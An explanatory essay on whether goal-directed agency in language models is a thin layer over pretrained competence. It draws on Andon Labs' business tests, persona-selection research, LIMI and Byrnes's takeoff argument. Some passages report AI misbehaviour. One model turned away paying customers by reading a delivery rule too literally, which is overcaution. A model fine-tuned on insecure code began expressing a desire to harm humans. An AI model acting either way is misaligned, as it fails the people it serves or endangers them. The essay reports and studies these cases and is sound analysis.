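# Is Goal-Directed Agency a Thin Layer over Pretrained Competence or a Separate, Harder Capability?

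## What is in dispute, and the terms it needs

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that has learned to predict text, most of it written by people. That training yields a great deal of competence. Current models write software, answer specialists' questions and prove theorems. An agent is a system that chooses actions, observes the results and revises its choices over many steps to bring about an outcome. Goal-directed agency is the capacity to do this. Researchers disagree about how much agency requires beyond the competence gained from predicting text. Some expect that a competent enough model needs only a little more training and some ordinary software to become a capable agent. Others think that agency comes from a different kind of learning, that text prediction supplies little of it, and that it will be harder to build than competence.

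Starting a company shows the difference. A current model can write every part of a business plan, including the market analysis, budget and website text. But as Steven Byrnes (2025) observed in *Foom & Doom 1*, no existing AI could then found the company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human intervention. If people were like current AIs, he wrote, we could do narrow parts of running a company but would need angels to assign the tasks and keep the larger project on track.

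At the end of November 2026 the AI safety startup Andon Labs tried a far smaller version of the same thing. In its test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models think up their own businesses and compete to earn the most from real customers. In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, Faisal (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon started five businesses each, with $1,000 of capital per business. After 77 hours all fifteen had lost money, between $18 and $503 each, and Claude had made eleven of the twelve sales. Few human founders would be in profit after three days, so the losses alone prove little. Claude's conversion rate is slightly better evidence, because it can be compared with that of businesses run by people. Claude turned 1.7% of advertising clicks into purchases, while those businesses typically manage about 4%.

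Models also fall short at ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models that lead its general index of AI capability. This shortfall could come from weak agency or from lack of skill at the task, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside.

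### How developers make an agent

Pretraining comes first and supplies most of what the model knows. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters so that the token which really came next would have received a higher probability. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. Pretraining loss measures how badly the resulting network predicts text it has not seen. For a text of N tokens:

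loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | all tokens before i)

If the network gives the true next token a probability of one in four every time, the loss is log 4, or about 1.39. If the probability is one in two, the loss falls to 0.69. A lower loss is better. Loss is also called log-perplexity, because raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the network is choosing among (four and two in these examples).

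Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else reliably. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because exam papers list one question after another. So developers then fine-tune it on demonstrations, such as a request followed by a good answer or a record of someone fixing a bug with command-line tools, using the same prediction loss. The model is still learning to imitate text, but from a smaller and better chosen set.

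Reinforcement learning (RL) is a different procedure. The model makes its own attempts at a task and a reward scores each one. The score may come from a second model that has learned to predict human ratings, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. In a simple version the update is

change in parameters ∝ (R − b) × ∇ log p(attempt)

where R is the reward for an attempt and b is the average reward over several attempts at the same task. The term ∇ log p(attempt) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that attempt more likely. Attempts that beat the average therefore become more probable, and the rest less so. No human example has to show the right action, so RL can in principle strengthen behaviour that nobody ever wrote down. It can only strengthen what the model at least occasionally does, though, and the reward for a long task may amount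 to a single number at the end, with no indication of which of a thousand steps earned it.

Post-training is all training after pretraining, and most of it is fine-tuning and RL. These methods are recent. Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) dates the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, to 2017, RL from human feedback and the chatbots that came with it to 2022, and long written chains of reasoning to 2024.

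The last piece is the scaffold, or harness, an ordinary program that runs the model. It places the goal and a description of the available tools in the model's input. The model outputs an action, such as a command to open a web page. The scaffold carries out the command, adds the result to the input and runs the model again. This loop repeats until the model marks the task as finished or the budget runs out. In the Andon Labs test, the tools included a US bank account, a debit card, a payment service, web hosting, a browser and email, and a model could also start further agents to work under it. The model's parameters usually stay fixed during this loop, so anything the agent retains from one step to the next must be in its input, which has a limited length called the context window, or in notes that the scaffold stores and retrieves.

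People who think agency is a thin layer hold that pretraining supplies most of the competence it needs, before post-training and scaffolding begin. Byrnes expects that LLMs will never carry out projects like building a billion-dollar company, however good those later stages become.

### Four things called agency

Part of the disagreement is about words. "Agency" in these arguments can mean any of four things:

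1. Execution: carrying out a given goal over many steps.
2. Exploration: finding out what the goal requires when nobody has spelled it out.
3. Lasting learning: gaining knowledge and skill from experience, and keeping them.
4. Goals of its own: holding aims that persist from one situation to the next, whoever is giving the instructions.

A system can have one of these without the others. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. GPT-6 Astra led the published ranking with an average of about $15,500 over five runs. The task is mostly execution, since the business already exists and the model knows from the start what it is supposed to sell. In the real-money test, nobody had told the later GPT-6.2 Astra what to sell or to whom, and it sold nothing. It read the rule that products must reach customers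 within 24 hours so literally that it turned away people ready to pay, and it filed 21 requests for human help. It still came first, with an average loss of $89 per business, because it had spent so little. Spending little and selling nothing met the instruction to finish with the most money better than anything the other two models tried, but it was useless for discovering what anyone would pay for. The comparison between the two tests is rough, because selling to real customers differs from selling to simulated ones in many ways besides having to work out what to sell.

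An agent built on Google's Gemini struggled with lasting learning when Andon Labs had it manage a café in Stockholm. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the agent did well at setting up the café. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, and obtained permits for outdoor seating. It did worse at daily running, ordering too much bread on some days and ordering too late on others, and it bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributed this to the context window, because the agent had no record of an old order once it had dropped out of the window. A written stock list might fix that fault. But a café manager also develops, over months, a feel for how much bread a wet Tuesday needs, and it is much less clear that notes can replace that. Byrnes is concerned with this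 broader kind of learning. On his account, general intelligence consists less in knowing things than in being able to work out what one does not yet know. His example is a person who sits down at an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot and improves rapidly within a few hours, without anyone running a research project first.

Having goals is easy to confuse with being good at something. *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) distinguishes a system's design objectives, meaning what its makers or evolution selected it to do well, from the goals the system itself has. Insects contribute to complex societies without understanding what they are contributing to. A trading program might accumulate money, and with it power over the economy, without aiming at either.

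Ngo then breaks goal-directed agency into six traits:

- self-awareness, an understanding that the system is part of the world and affects it;
- planning, the consideration of many possible courses of action, long ones included;
- consequentialism, which in his usage means choosing among plans by the value of their outcomes;
- scale, or sensitivity to effects that are far away or far in the future;
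- coherence, the system's inner unity behind the plan it judges best;
- flexibility, the ability to change the plan as circumstances change.

Each of the six is a matter of degree. A satellite navigator that reroutes drivers around traffic is consequentialist to a limited extent, and a calculator probably has none of the six. They also don't have to be in a single neural network. Ngo allows that a group of systems could have them jointly, and something similar happens when a person sets the goal, a model plans and a scaffold carries out the steps.

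Execution and exploration draw mostly on planning, consequentialism and flexibility, while scale and coherence matter most for a system with goals of its own. Nothing on the list corresponds to lasting learning, which Byrnes considers nearly central. So two people who both doubt that language models are agents may have quite different gaps in mind. Similarly, someone who cites the growing length of the tasks that models complete has shown progress in execution, and a critic who replies that the models learn nothing from one job to the next has not contradicted them.

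Ngo also argued that agency does not simply emerge as systems become more intelligent. In his view, it is a set of abilities that will not appear unless something in training selects for them. He could imagine language models that answer questions no human can answer and still have none of the six traits. In one sense this supports the view that agency is a separate capability, but it leaves open how much training agency requires. If a modest amount of RL on top of pretraining is enough to select for these abilities, agency could be separate in Ngo's sense and still be a thin layer.

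### The detour argument

How hard it is to add goal-directed agency to a pretrained model matters because of a dispute about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Language models have improved step by step and in public, and many researchers take this as a sign that takeoff will be gradual too. According to the detour argument, progress in language models isn't evidence about takeoff. In Byrnes's version, the power of LLMs comes almost entirely from imitating human text, which brings impressive abilities early but has a natural ceiling at about what humans already know. The AI that eventually passes us will be a different kind of learner, one that has to work things out for itself. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work,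 but getting it from there to far beyond any human takes very little more. Early on, a learner of this kind would be so much weaker than the language models of its day that hardly anyone would use it or pay it much attention. By the time it was plainly useful, it would be most of the way to superintelligence. On this view, the smooth progress of language models gives someone who expects a sudden takeoff no reason to change their mind.

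Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance treat LLMs as being on a smooth path to superintelligence, which would put him in a small minority. Weaker forms of his premise are more common. In *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, say it is unclear whether LLMs will get there, and that their warning is about superintelligence, however it is reached. *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* counts Yudkowsky among those who are highly confident that AI will kill everyone but only moderately confident that this AI will involve an LLM.

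Whether agents need a new kind of learning is a separate question from how long it would take to arrive, though people often conflate the two. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Yann LeCun, for years a leading AI scientist at Meta, as saying that scaling LLMs will not by itself reach human-level AI. People often conclude from this that such AI must be far off. Alexander responds with Lindy's Law, a crude rule of thumb that something that has lasted t years has an even chance of lasting t more, and a one-in-four chance of ending within t/3. The transformer architecture was nine years old when he wrote, so by this rule even someone sure that LLMs are a dead end should expect a 25% chance of an equally large advance within three years.

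Both the alarming and the calming arguments from the premise depend on agency being something that language models lack and cannot easily acquire. If agency is easy to add, each better base model is also most of a better agent, so language models are the main route to agents and their progress measures progress toward agents. If it is hard to add, that measure may fail. Pretraining loss could keep falling and exam scores rising for years while the ability to found and run a company hardly improved, and that ability could then arrive from elsewhere on its own schedule. The measure would not necessarily fail, since a separate capability can also grow slowly and in plain view. Byrnes treats his premise as testable. He says outright that he could be wrong about LLMs, and he expects the answer quite soon.

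## The case that agency is a thin layer

The case for a thin layer starts with the training text. People wrote most of it, usually to get something done, such as selling a car or describing a bug clearly enough that a colleague would fix it. What they wrote depended on what they wanted and believed, so a network that predicts the next word well has to keep track of people's goals and beliefs, the plans that follow from them, and where those plans lead. If so, a good enough base model already contains the parts of an agent. It lacks a settled goal, because it will continue text by any author, and it is unsteady, because it will switch authors whenever the text seems to. Post-training makes one kind of author the default, and a scaffold gives the model tools and a loop to act in. Neither step has to teach the model how to pursue a goal, because it already learned that by predicting what people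 wrote.

The evidence is stronger for the first steps of this argument, which concern what a predictor learns, than for the last step, the claim that little needs to be added to make the predictor an agent.

### Authors inside the predictor

The argument starts from two claims in *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022). The first is that a language model, while predicting the next word, sometimes forms a rough and incomplete representation of what the writer believes, wants and intends. The second is that this representation shapes the words the model produces, much as a person's intentions shape what they write. Andreas called such a network a model of agents "in a narrow sense", but did not think the network as a whole was an agent.

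His reasoning uses a standard picture of action from philosophy, in which beliefs and desires produce intentions, and intentions produce actions. Suppose that authors with beliefs B and desires D occur in the population with probability p(B, D). Such an author forms an intention I with probability p(I | B, D), and then writes a text U with probability p(U | I). The training data contain only the texts, so the network learns

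p(U) = Σ p(U | I) × p(I | B, D) × p(B, D)

where the sum runs over every combination of beliefs, desires and intentions. By the ordinary rules of probability, the best possible guess at the next word is then a weighted average:

p(next word | text so far) = Σ p(next word | author, text so far) × p(author | text so far)

Here "author" stands for one such combination. The last factor is an estimate of who is writing, and it becomes more precise as the text goes on. Andreas gives the example of an unfinished sentence about the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes they are, but a plausible continuation depends on guessing what else someone who does would believe. But the equation only describes what a perfect predictor would output. A real network might come close to those outputs without computing anything that resembles an author, so the claim needs to be tested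 with experiments.

Andreas ran a small experiment with an imaginary encyclopedia written by three kinds of author in equal numbers. The first kind believes one set of statements, the second believes a different set, and the third believes everything in both, contradictions included. He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without labeling who wrote which, and trained a small network to predict them. Of the articles the network then produced, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. A simple classifier could identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first kind of author, it produced that author's statements 89% of the time. The network's articles contradicted one another and did not describe a coherent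 world, but it could still write like one consistent author when its internal state matched that author.

Networks trained on real text show something similar. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One neuron tracked whether a review was favourable with 92% accuracy, and when the researchers held it at an extreme value, the network wrote glowing or hostile reviews to match. Belinda Li and colleagues later found that language models given laboratory instructions held information about which beakers were full. When the researchers edited a model's internal state to represent a full beaker as empty, the model stopped producing instructions to pour it out.

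Andreas's closest evidence about goals comes from TruthfulQA, a test made of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, the model answered about 38% truthfully. When the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who had thought carefully and wanted to get them right, the figure rose to 58%. With a prompt full of conspiracy theories, it fell below 20%. None of these prompts contained any information about the questions. The model already had knowledge that it used only when predicting someone who would use it, and a few sentences of text were enough to bring it out. This is a very small-scale version of the thin-layer argument, in which the behavior changed without any further training.

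But a favourable review, a full beaker and a wish to be truthful are all much simpler than a plan with many steps. Andreas acknowledged that the experiments show narrow slices of belief and desire that are useful for particular tasks. He also wrote that language models lacked several things needed for robust autonomous decisions, including ways to form long-term memories and solve planning problems, and that some of these would require new modelling techniques. Planning algorithms search through branching possibilities for as long as a problem requires, whereas a network of fixed depth does a fixed amount of computation per token. Models can get around the fixed depth by writing out intermediate steps, as he noted, but in 2022 those steps quickly used up a context window of a few thousand tokens. Windows have since grown to a million tokens or more, so the objection about fixed depth is now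 much weaker, but the objection about memory still largely holds.

Andreas still thought that text was the right place to start. A child is predisposed to learn language and still needs years of live interaction with adults. Raising a machine the same way from scratch would take far too long for research. If a model can learn from text alone even roughly how beliefs, wants and words fit together, its interactive training can be much shorter. This claim is weaker than the thin-layer view, because the remaining training could still take a long time.

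### Picking one character

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, real and fictional, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They credit the idea to earlier writers, including Andreas and the pseudonymous janus, whose 2022 essay *Simulators* distinguished the network that runs a simulation from the characters in it. On this account, the goals a user sees in an AI assistant belong to the Assistant character.

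One of their examples is a story completed by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he has wanted the same job for his entire career. In the model's completion, David writes a lukewarm reference, which hurts her chances. To write this, the model has to represent two people's conflicting aims and how faint praise affects a hiring decision. Base models can even serve as crude assistants without further training. In 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues did this by placing fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request.

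Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect post-training to select an existing character in the language model, though they take seriously the possibility that it builds a new agent instead. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour from nothing, as it did in AlphaZero, which had no human games to copy. But they argue that post-training may add little that is fundamentally new. They add that a model which can already simulate people pursuing all sorts of goals has a general-purpose mechanism for pursuing goals, and that adapting it is easier than developing a second one. They compare this with evolution, which reworked the same forelimb bones for different uses in different vertebrates.

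Some of their evidence comes from looking inside models. Christina Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in models' internal activity that corresponds to being the Assistant. The same direction already exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Other evidence comes from a side effect of fine-tuning. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to simple requests, it also began to express a desire to harm humans. This is easier to explain if the training shifted the model toward the kind of character who would sabotage a user's code than if it only taught a coding habit. The effect disappears when the training prompts ask for insecure code outright, presumably because a decent character would then write it too.

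This is good evidence that post-training selects temperament. It is less clear that it also selects ability, and the thin-layer view needs both. A base model can contain many honest and spiteful characters without containing any who could keep a company running for a year. Marks and colleagues say the extent to which post-training only brings out what is already there is "very poorly understood", and they cite evidence on both sides. In one study, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data. In another, small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seem to have acquired the skill from scratch. Marks and colleagues also expect the argument from elicitation to weaken as developers put more computation into post-training. Up to early 2026 they had not seen this happen. Post-training had grown a great deal during 2025, but their account seemed to predict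 assistants' behaviour as well as before.

### Unhobbling

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an engineering version of this argument in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He asked what a model could do if developers removed the obstacles in its way, a process he called "unhobbling". A person who had to answer a hard mathematics problem with the first thing that came to mind would do badly, even if they were good at mathematics. Language models worked under that restriction until researchers prompted them to reason step by step. His other examples included reinforcement learning from human ratings, tools, scaffolds, longer context windows and better post-training in general. Many of these use only a small fraction of the computation that pretraining does.

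His best evidence comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which ran versions of GPT-4 with the same base model on a set of agent tasks. The base model alone completed 5% of them, and the version OpenAI released, with its original post-training, completed 20%. With better post-training, tools and a better scaffold, the model completed nearly 40%. Pretraining was the same throughout, so the nearly eightfold improvement came from what was added afterwards. Proponents of the thin-layer view take this to mean that the ability was present from the start and was gradually drawn out. The results are equally consistent with post-training having taught the model things about acting that it had not known. Even the best version failed more than 60% of the tasks.

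Aschenbrenner thought that the largest remaining gain would come from letting models think for longer. He estimated that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. GPT-4 could use a few hundred tokens coherently, equivalent to a person spending a few minutes on each problem, while several million tokens would be equivalent to months of work. He argued that the raw ability was mostly there, and that "a small amount of RL" might be enough to teach a model to notice its errors, make plans and search for alternatives. He called this an outer loop around what the model could already do. He also expected long context windows to solve what he called the onboarding problem. He compared GPT-4 to a clever new employee who arrived five minutes ago and has not yet read any of the company's documents. He expected these changes, together with the ability to use a computer, to turn a chatbot into something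 like a remote co-worker by 2027.

Much of this has happened. Models now reason at length before they answer, and they routinely operate browsers and command lines. Long-term memory, the first item on Aschenbrenner's list of remaining hobbles, is still a weak point. The café agent in Stockholm, for example, lost track of its own orders. Using the word "unhobbling" also assumes part of what it should help to establish. A hobbled horse can already run, so calling missing memory or poor judgement over long projects a hobble presupposes that the model already has the underlying ability, which Byrnes denies. Aschenbrenner did acknowledge that unhobbling might not go as far as he hoped, and that the result could be expert chatbots instead of expert co-workers.

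The newest version of this case comes from OpenAI's chief scientist. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) writes that the field's many methods are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from one much simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. From a distance, he says, AI may instead look like ordinary software, with a separate technique behind each ability. He also uses this claim to argue for a policy. If most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, it makes sense for AI companies to track pretraining loss together and use it in shared safety standards.

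Kaplan (2026), his counterpart at Anthropic, replied twelve days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) says in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the measure misses at least half the picture.

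He bases this partly on OpenAI's own figures. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, but the slow earlier period fits Pachocki's view less well. Mowshowitz notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. The comparison is imperfect, because the sample of held-out text is small and a change in how the models divide text into tokens may have distorted it, but it covers the years in which chatbots began to turn into agents.

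Pachocki's side can reply that GPT-4's base model may have contained far more capability than anyone knew how to bring out in 2023. That is quite possible, but if so, the layer took one of the best-funded laboratories in the world almost three years to build. "Thin" can mean that the layer needs little computation, needs little data or is quick to invent. The argument usually relies on the first two meanings, while the speed of takeoff depends a good deal on the third.

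### How much a small addition buys

Computation is the easiest of these to measure. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, looked for a common unit in which to compare improvements as different as a web browser and a better prompt. They settled on the compute-equivalent gain, meaning the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computation to get the same benefit without the improvement. To find it:

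1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with an amount of computation C, and measure its performance.
2. Add the improvement and measure the performance again.
3. Estimate C′, the computation that would have produced this higher performance with no improvement added.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Toolformer makes a good worked example. Its developers took GPT-J, a model with about six billion parameters, and fine-tuned it to call on a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. Training GPT-J had taken about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations. The fine-tuning took about 10¹⁹ more, or less than a thousandth as many. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, the result beat GPT-3, a far larger model that had taken about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. The gain is therefore at least

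C′ / C = (3.1 × 10²³) / (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 20

So roughly 0.1% extra compute improved performance as much as a twentyfold increase in training would have. The true gain is probably somewhat less than twentyfold, because the definition assumes efficient training and GPT-3 was, by later standards, much too large for the amount of text it was trained on. The gain also varied by task. It was about sevenfold on question answering, and there was no significant gain on translation, even though one of the five tools was a translation system.

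Scaffolds can do as well without any training. Language Agent Tree Search, for example, has a model try different actions, score the results and return to the more promising branches. With this scaffold, GPT-3.5 solved more short programming problems than GPT-4 did with a basic prompt. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took ten times as much computation to train, which would make the scaffold worth more than a tenfold increase in training computation. However, each problem takes about 80 times as much computation to solve with the scaffold. Most improvements they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some more than twentyfold, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

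They also found that many of these techniques only start to work once a model is large enough. This supports the thin-layer view, since a technique that helps a strong model a lot and a weak one not at all must be drawing on something the strong model already has.

However, the measure is of little use for assessing agency itself. It compares a model that has an improvement with a bigger model that lacks it, so it requires a task that the bigger model can at least partly do unaided. A bare language model cannot play Minecraft or run a chemistry experiment, so Davidson and colleagues give no figure for many of the scaffolds that turn models into agents. In some of those cases, the scaffold was plainly not enough. When Megan Kinniment and colleagues tested four agents in 2023, the agents could generally find a password in a file system, but none managed to create a Bitcoin wallet. The survey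 also leaves out human labour, including the time researchers spend finding each improvement.

### Seventy-eight examples

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *LIMI* ("Less Is More for Intelligent Agency"), which set out to show that a model needs very few examples to become a good agent, provided they are the right ones. They assembled 78 requests. Sixty came from the real work of developers and researchers, and GPT-5 wrote the other 18 from code changes on GitHub. Four doctoral students then worked through the requests with GPT-5 in a command-line program, repeating each one until it succeeded. The records of these sessions include the model's reasoning, its use of tools, the results and the students' comments. They average 42,400 tokens each, so the whole training set is about 3.3 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the trillions used in pretraining.

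Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-4.5, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, on these 78 examples, and its score on the AgencyBench test rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. Fine-tuning the same model on 10,000 examples from an existing collection for coding agents raised its score only to 47.8%, and two other collections lowered it. The 78 examples also doubled the score of a smaller version of the model, from 17.0% to 34.3%. This was still below the larger version's score before fine-tuning, as one would expect if most of the ability comes from the underlying model.

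The result is striking but narrower than it looks. AgencyBench has only ten tasks. One is to build a web version of the board game Gomoku, from a basic board up to a strong computer opponent, and the sample request that Xiao and colleagues print is for the same thing. With so few tasks, one that closely matches a training example can shift the average by several points. The gains elsewhere were small. On established tests of coding and tool use, the average rose from 48.7% to 50.0% without the command-line program. With the program, it rose from 42.1% to 45.6%, averaging the seven scores other than AgencyBench's. GLM-4.5 did worse on these tests with the program than without it, and fine-tuning recovered part of the loss. Some of what the model learned from the 78 examples may have been how to work in that particular program, which the students had also used to make them.

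It is also unclear which kind of agency the model gained. Xiao and colleagues define agency as including discovering problems and forming hypotheses, but their Gomoku request has five subtasks that specify what to deliver and how to judge it, down to how many milliseconds the computer opponent may take per move. A model that handles this well has become better at execution. It has had little occasion to explore, which GPT-6.2 Astra struggled to do when it had to come up with a business on its own.

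### What the cheap step rests on

The most serious objection to LIMI is that Xiao and colleagues started with GLM-4.5, a model that had already been trained as an agent. According to its developers' report, *GLM-4.5* (2025), the model had gone through reinforcement learning on web searches that required several steps of reasoning and on software tasks from real projects, with automatic checks on the results. The 78 examples were a final adjustment to a model that could already act as an agent. Training GLM-4.5's base model on the same examples would have been a much better test of whether agency is a thin layer over pretraining, but LIMI does not include that comparison.

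Zhipu's work on the successor model supports the same conclusion. *GLM-5* (2026) reports a significant expansion of the agent and coding data used in fine-tuning, and a large number of new training environments, many of them built around long tasks. Zhipu would have had little reason to add these if it could have got the same result from 78 examples. It seems that a few good examples help a model show what it can do on a familiar kind of task, but that wider ability takes much more training. It is also possible, though less likely, that Zhipu had not learned to choose examples well.

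Other developers now train for agency earlier, in a stage called mid-training, which follows the main pretraining run and continues next-token prediction on more specialised text. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) reports that a small model's performance on an agent benchmark rose with the logarithm of the number of mid-training tokens, so each equal gain required several times as much data as the last. Performance improved markedly within the first 34 billion tokens and rose by more than 6% over the full 340 billion. Even the first 34 billion tokens are about ten thousand times as many as LIMI used, although the paper describes the training as efficient because the early gains come soon.

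Mid-training also makes it harder to say where the layer begins, because the text includes records of AI agents at work. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes more than a million task instances made for this purpose. An agent attempts each one, and the developers keep the valid, complete records. They then measure progress by how well the model predicts the actions of competent agents in records it has not seen. Since the training method is still prediction, Pachocki could fairly count all of this as part of the predictor and say that the later stages only harness it. But the original argument was that models learn to pursue goals from text that people wrote for their own purposes, and these records come from agents that somebody had to train first. The same is true of LIMI's 78 examples, in which the agent was GPT-5.

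## The case that agency needs a different kind of learning

Zhipu responded to the limits of its agents by training them on more tasks in more environments, which makes sense if agency comes with practice. Some researchers think no amount of practice will be enough, because a network that starts by predicting text is learning in the wrong way or about the wrong thing. Steven Byrnes thinks language models cannot work things out for themselves as people do. Richard Sutton and David Silver, who did much to create modern RL, hold that goals and knowledge must come from a system's own actions and their results. Yann LeCun thinks an agent needs a learned model of what its actions cause, so that it can plan. These views differ on what is missing, so a result that counts against one may not count against the others, though people often group them together as "LLMs are a dead end".

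### An undiscovered core

Byrnes focuses mainly on exploration and on the lasting learning that lets people build on what they find. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that there is an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and he offers the human brain as proof. People found companies and invent sciences, so some algorithm can do these things. The instructions for building it have to fit in the genome, which is small, and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Our ancestors on the African savannah did not evolve to design rockets, so rocket designers must be using a general ability that evolved for other purposes. Byrnes thinks most of this ability is in the cortex, the brain's outer sheet, made of about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each. He regards the cortex as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts from a random state. Neuroscientists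 have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do, and none has produced a simulation of much practical use.

This argument shows that some algorithm can produce capable agents without first training on internet text, but not that a network trained on text can't become one. The cortex may even do much the same thing as a transformer, building a predictive model of the world, while older parts of the brain supply the drives and select the actions. In that case a language model would need an addition, perhaps a modest one, and the thin-layer view would be roughly right. Byrnes says he believes LLMs will never become capable agents, but that he won't argue for this in that essay.

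He does explain why he thinks imitation is the wrong starting point. When someone tells him something he doesn't understand, he notices and asks about it, whereas pretraining rewards something closer to repeating the sentence on similar occasions. Children who grow up without a grammatical language will create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with a new sign language. A language model trained from scratch on text without grammar would never produce grammar. The comparison is a little unfair, because the children had one another to talk to and reasons to want to be understood, while the model would have only the text. But it shows that people can create structure that was absent from what they observed, and training on prediction alone doesn't reward a network for doing that.

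The same difference affects how AI would take up a new line of work. Many economists expect people to carry out a research project each time AI moves into a field such as industrial design. People who expect language models to become generally capable often agree that the projects will be needed, but expect AIs to do them. Byrnes expects the projects to become unnecessary. He argues that humans are eight billion copies of basically one brain design, and a person who wants to do industrial design just learns how. To prepare a language model to run a restaurant, he says, developers might collect emails and files from many successful owners or build a simulated restaurant for RL, but no human restaurateur ever trained that way.

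Developers can reply that they need to do this only a limited number of times, because a model that has practised in enough simulated workplaces may be able to manage an unfamiliar one. That is quite possible, though LIMI's small gains outside its own benchmark suggest that a few examples aren't enough.

Byrnes thinks his prediction that LLMs will never run large projects alone holds even with RL on automatically checked tasks. In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (mid-2026), he still believes that humans can figure things out, especially over long periods, in a way that LLMs never will. But he finds it tricky to predict from this what future models will fail to do. He is confident that they won't invent technology centuries ahead of ours and colonise the galaxy, but he only leans toward thinking that they couldn't wipe out humanity. The galaxy prediction is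 very hard to test, so the one about a billion-dollar company in his 2025 essay remains more useful.

The most detailed objection comes from a commenter on *Foom & Doom 1*, who accepts that a better kind of learner may exist but doubts that it would stay separate from language models. Human brains don't imitate text on the scale that LLMs do, but developers could train a brain-like learner on the same text, and it would probably perform better as a result. Early versions that were too weak to be useful alone could work with an LLM. The commenter adds that even a simple core may take a long time to find, since the core of a modern LLM could be explained in about 30 pages but took many years of research to develop. If the commenter is right, Byrnes's premise that agency needs a different kind of learning would be true, but that learning could arrive as an addition to a pretrained model, and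 the detour argument would be much weaker.

### What the Riemann proof changes

Byrnes's view raises the question of why nobody has found the core already, given how much money it would make. He concedes that very profitable inventions rarely go unnoticed for years after they become possible, though wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin did. Causal inference also confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others provided a simple framework. But nobody was spending billions of dollars on improving suitcases, so he also cites the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. It carried a million-dollar prize and was still unsolved in 2025. He suggests that even billions of dollars might not have been enough to solve it, and that the eventual proof could still be elegant in hindsight.

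On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the hypothesis with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

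Byrnes's main point still holds. A problem can go unsolved for 167 years, despite fame and a large prize, and still have a solution. If anything, the proof makes the problem a better analogy for an algorithm that he thinks exists but nobody has found. The proof gives less support to his suggestion that the answer may be simple. Romero (2026) notes in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians often greatly shorten a first proof, so an elegant one may still appear.

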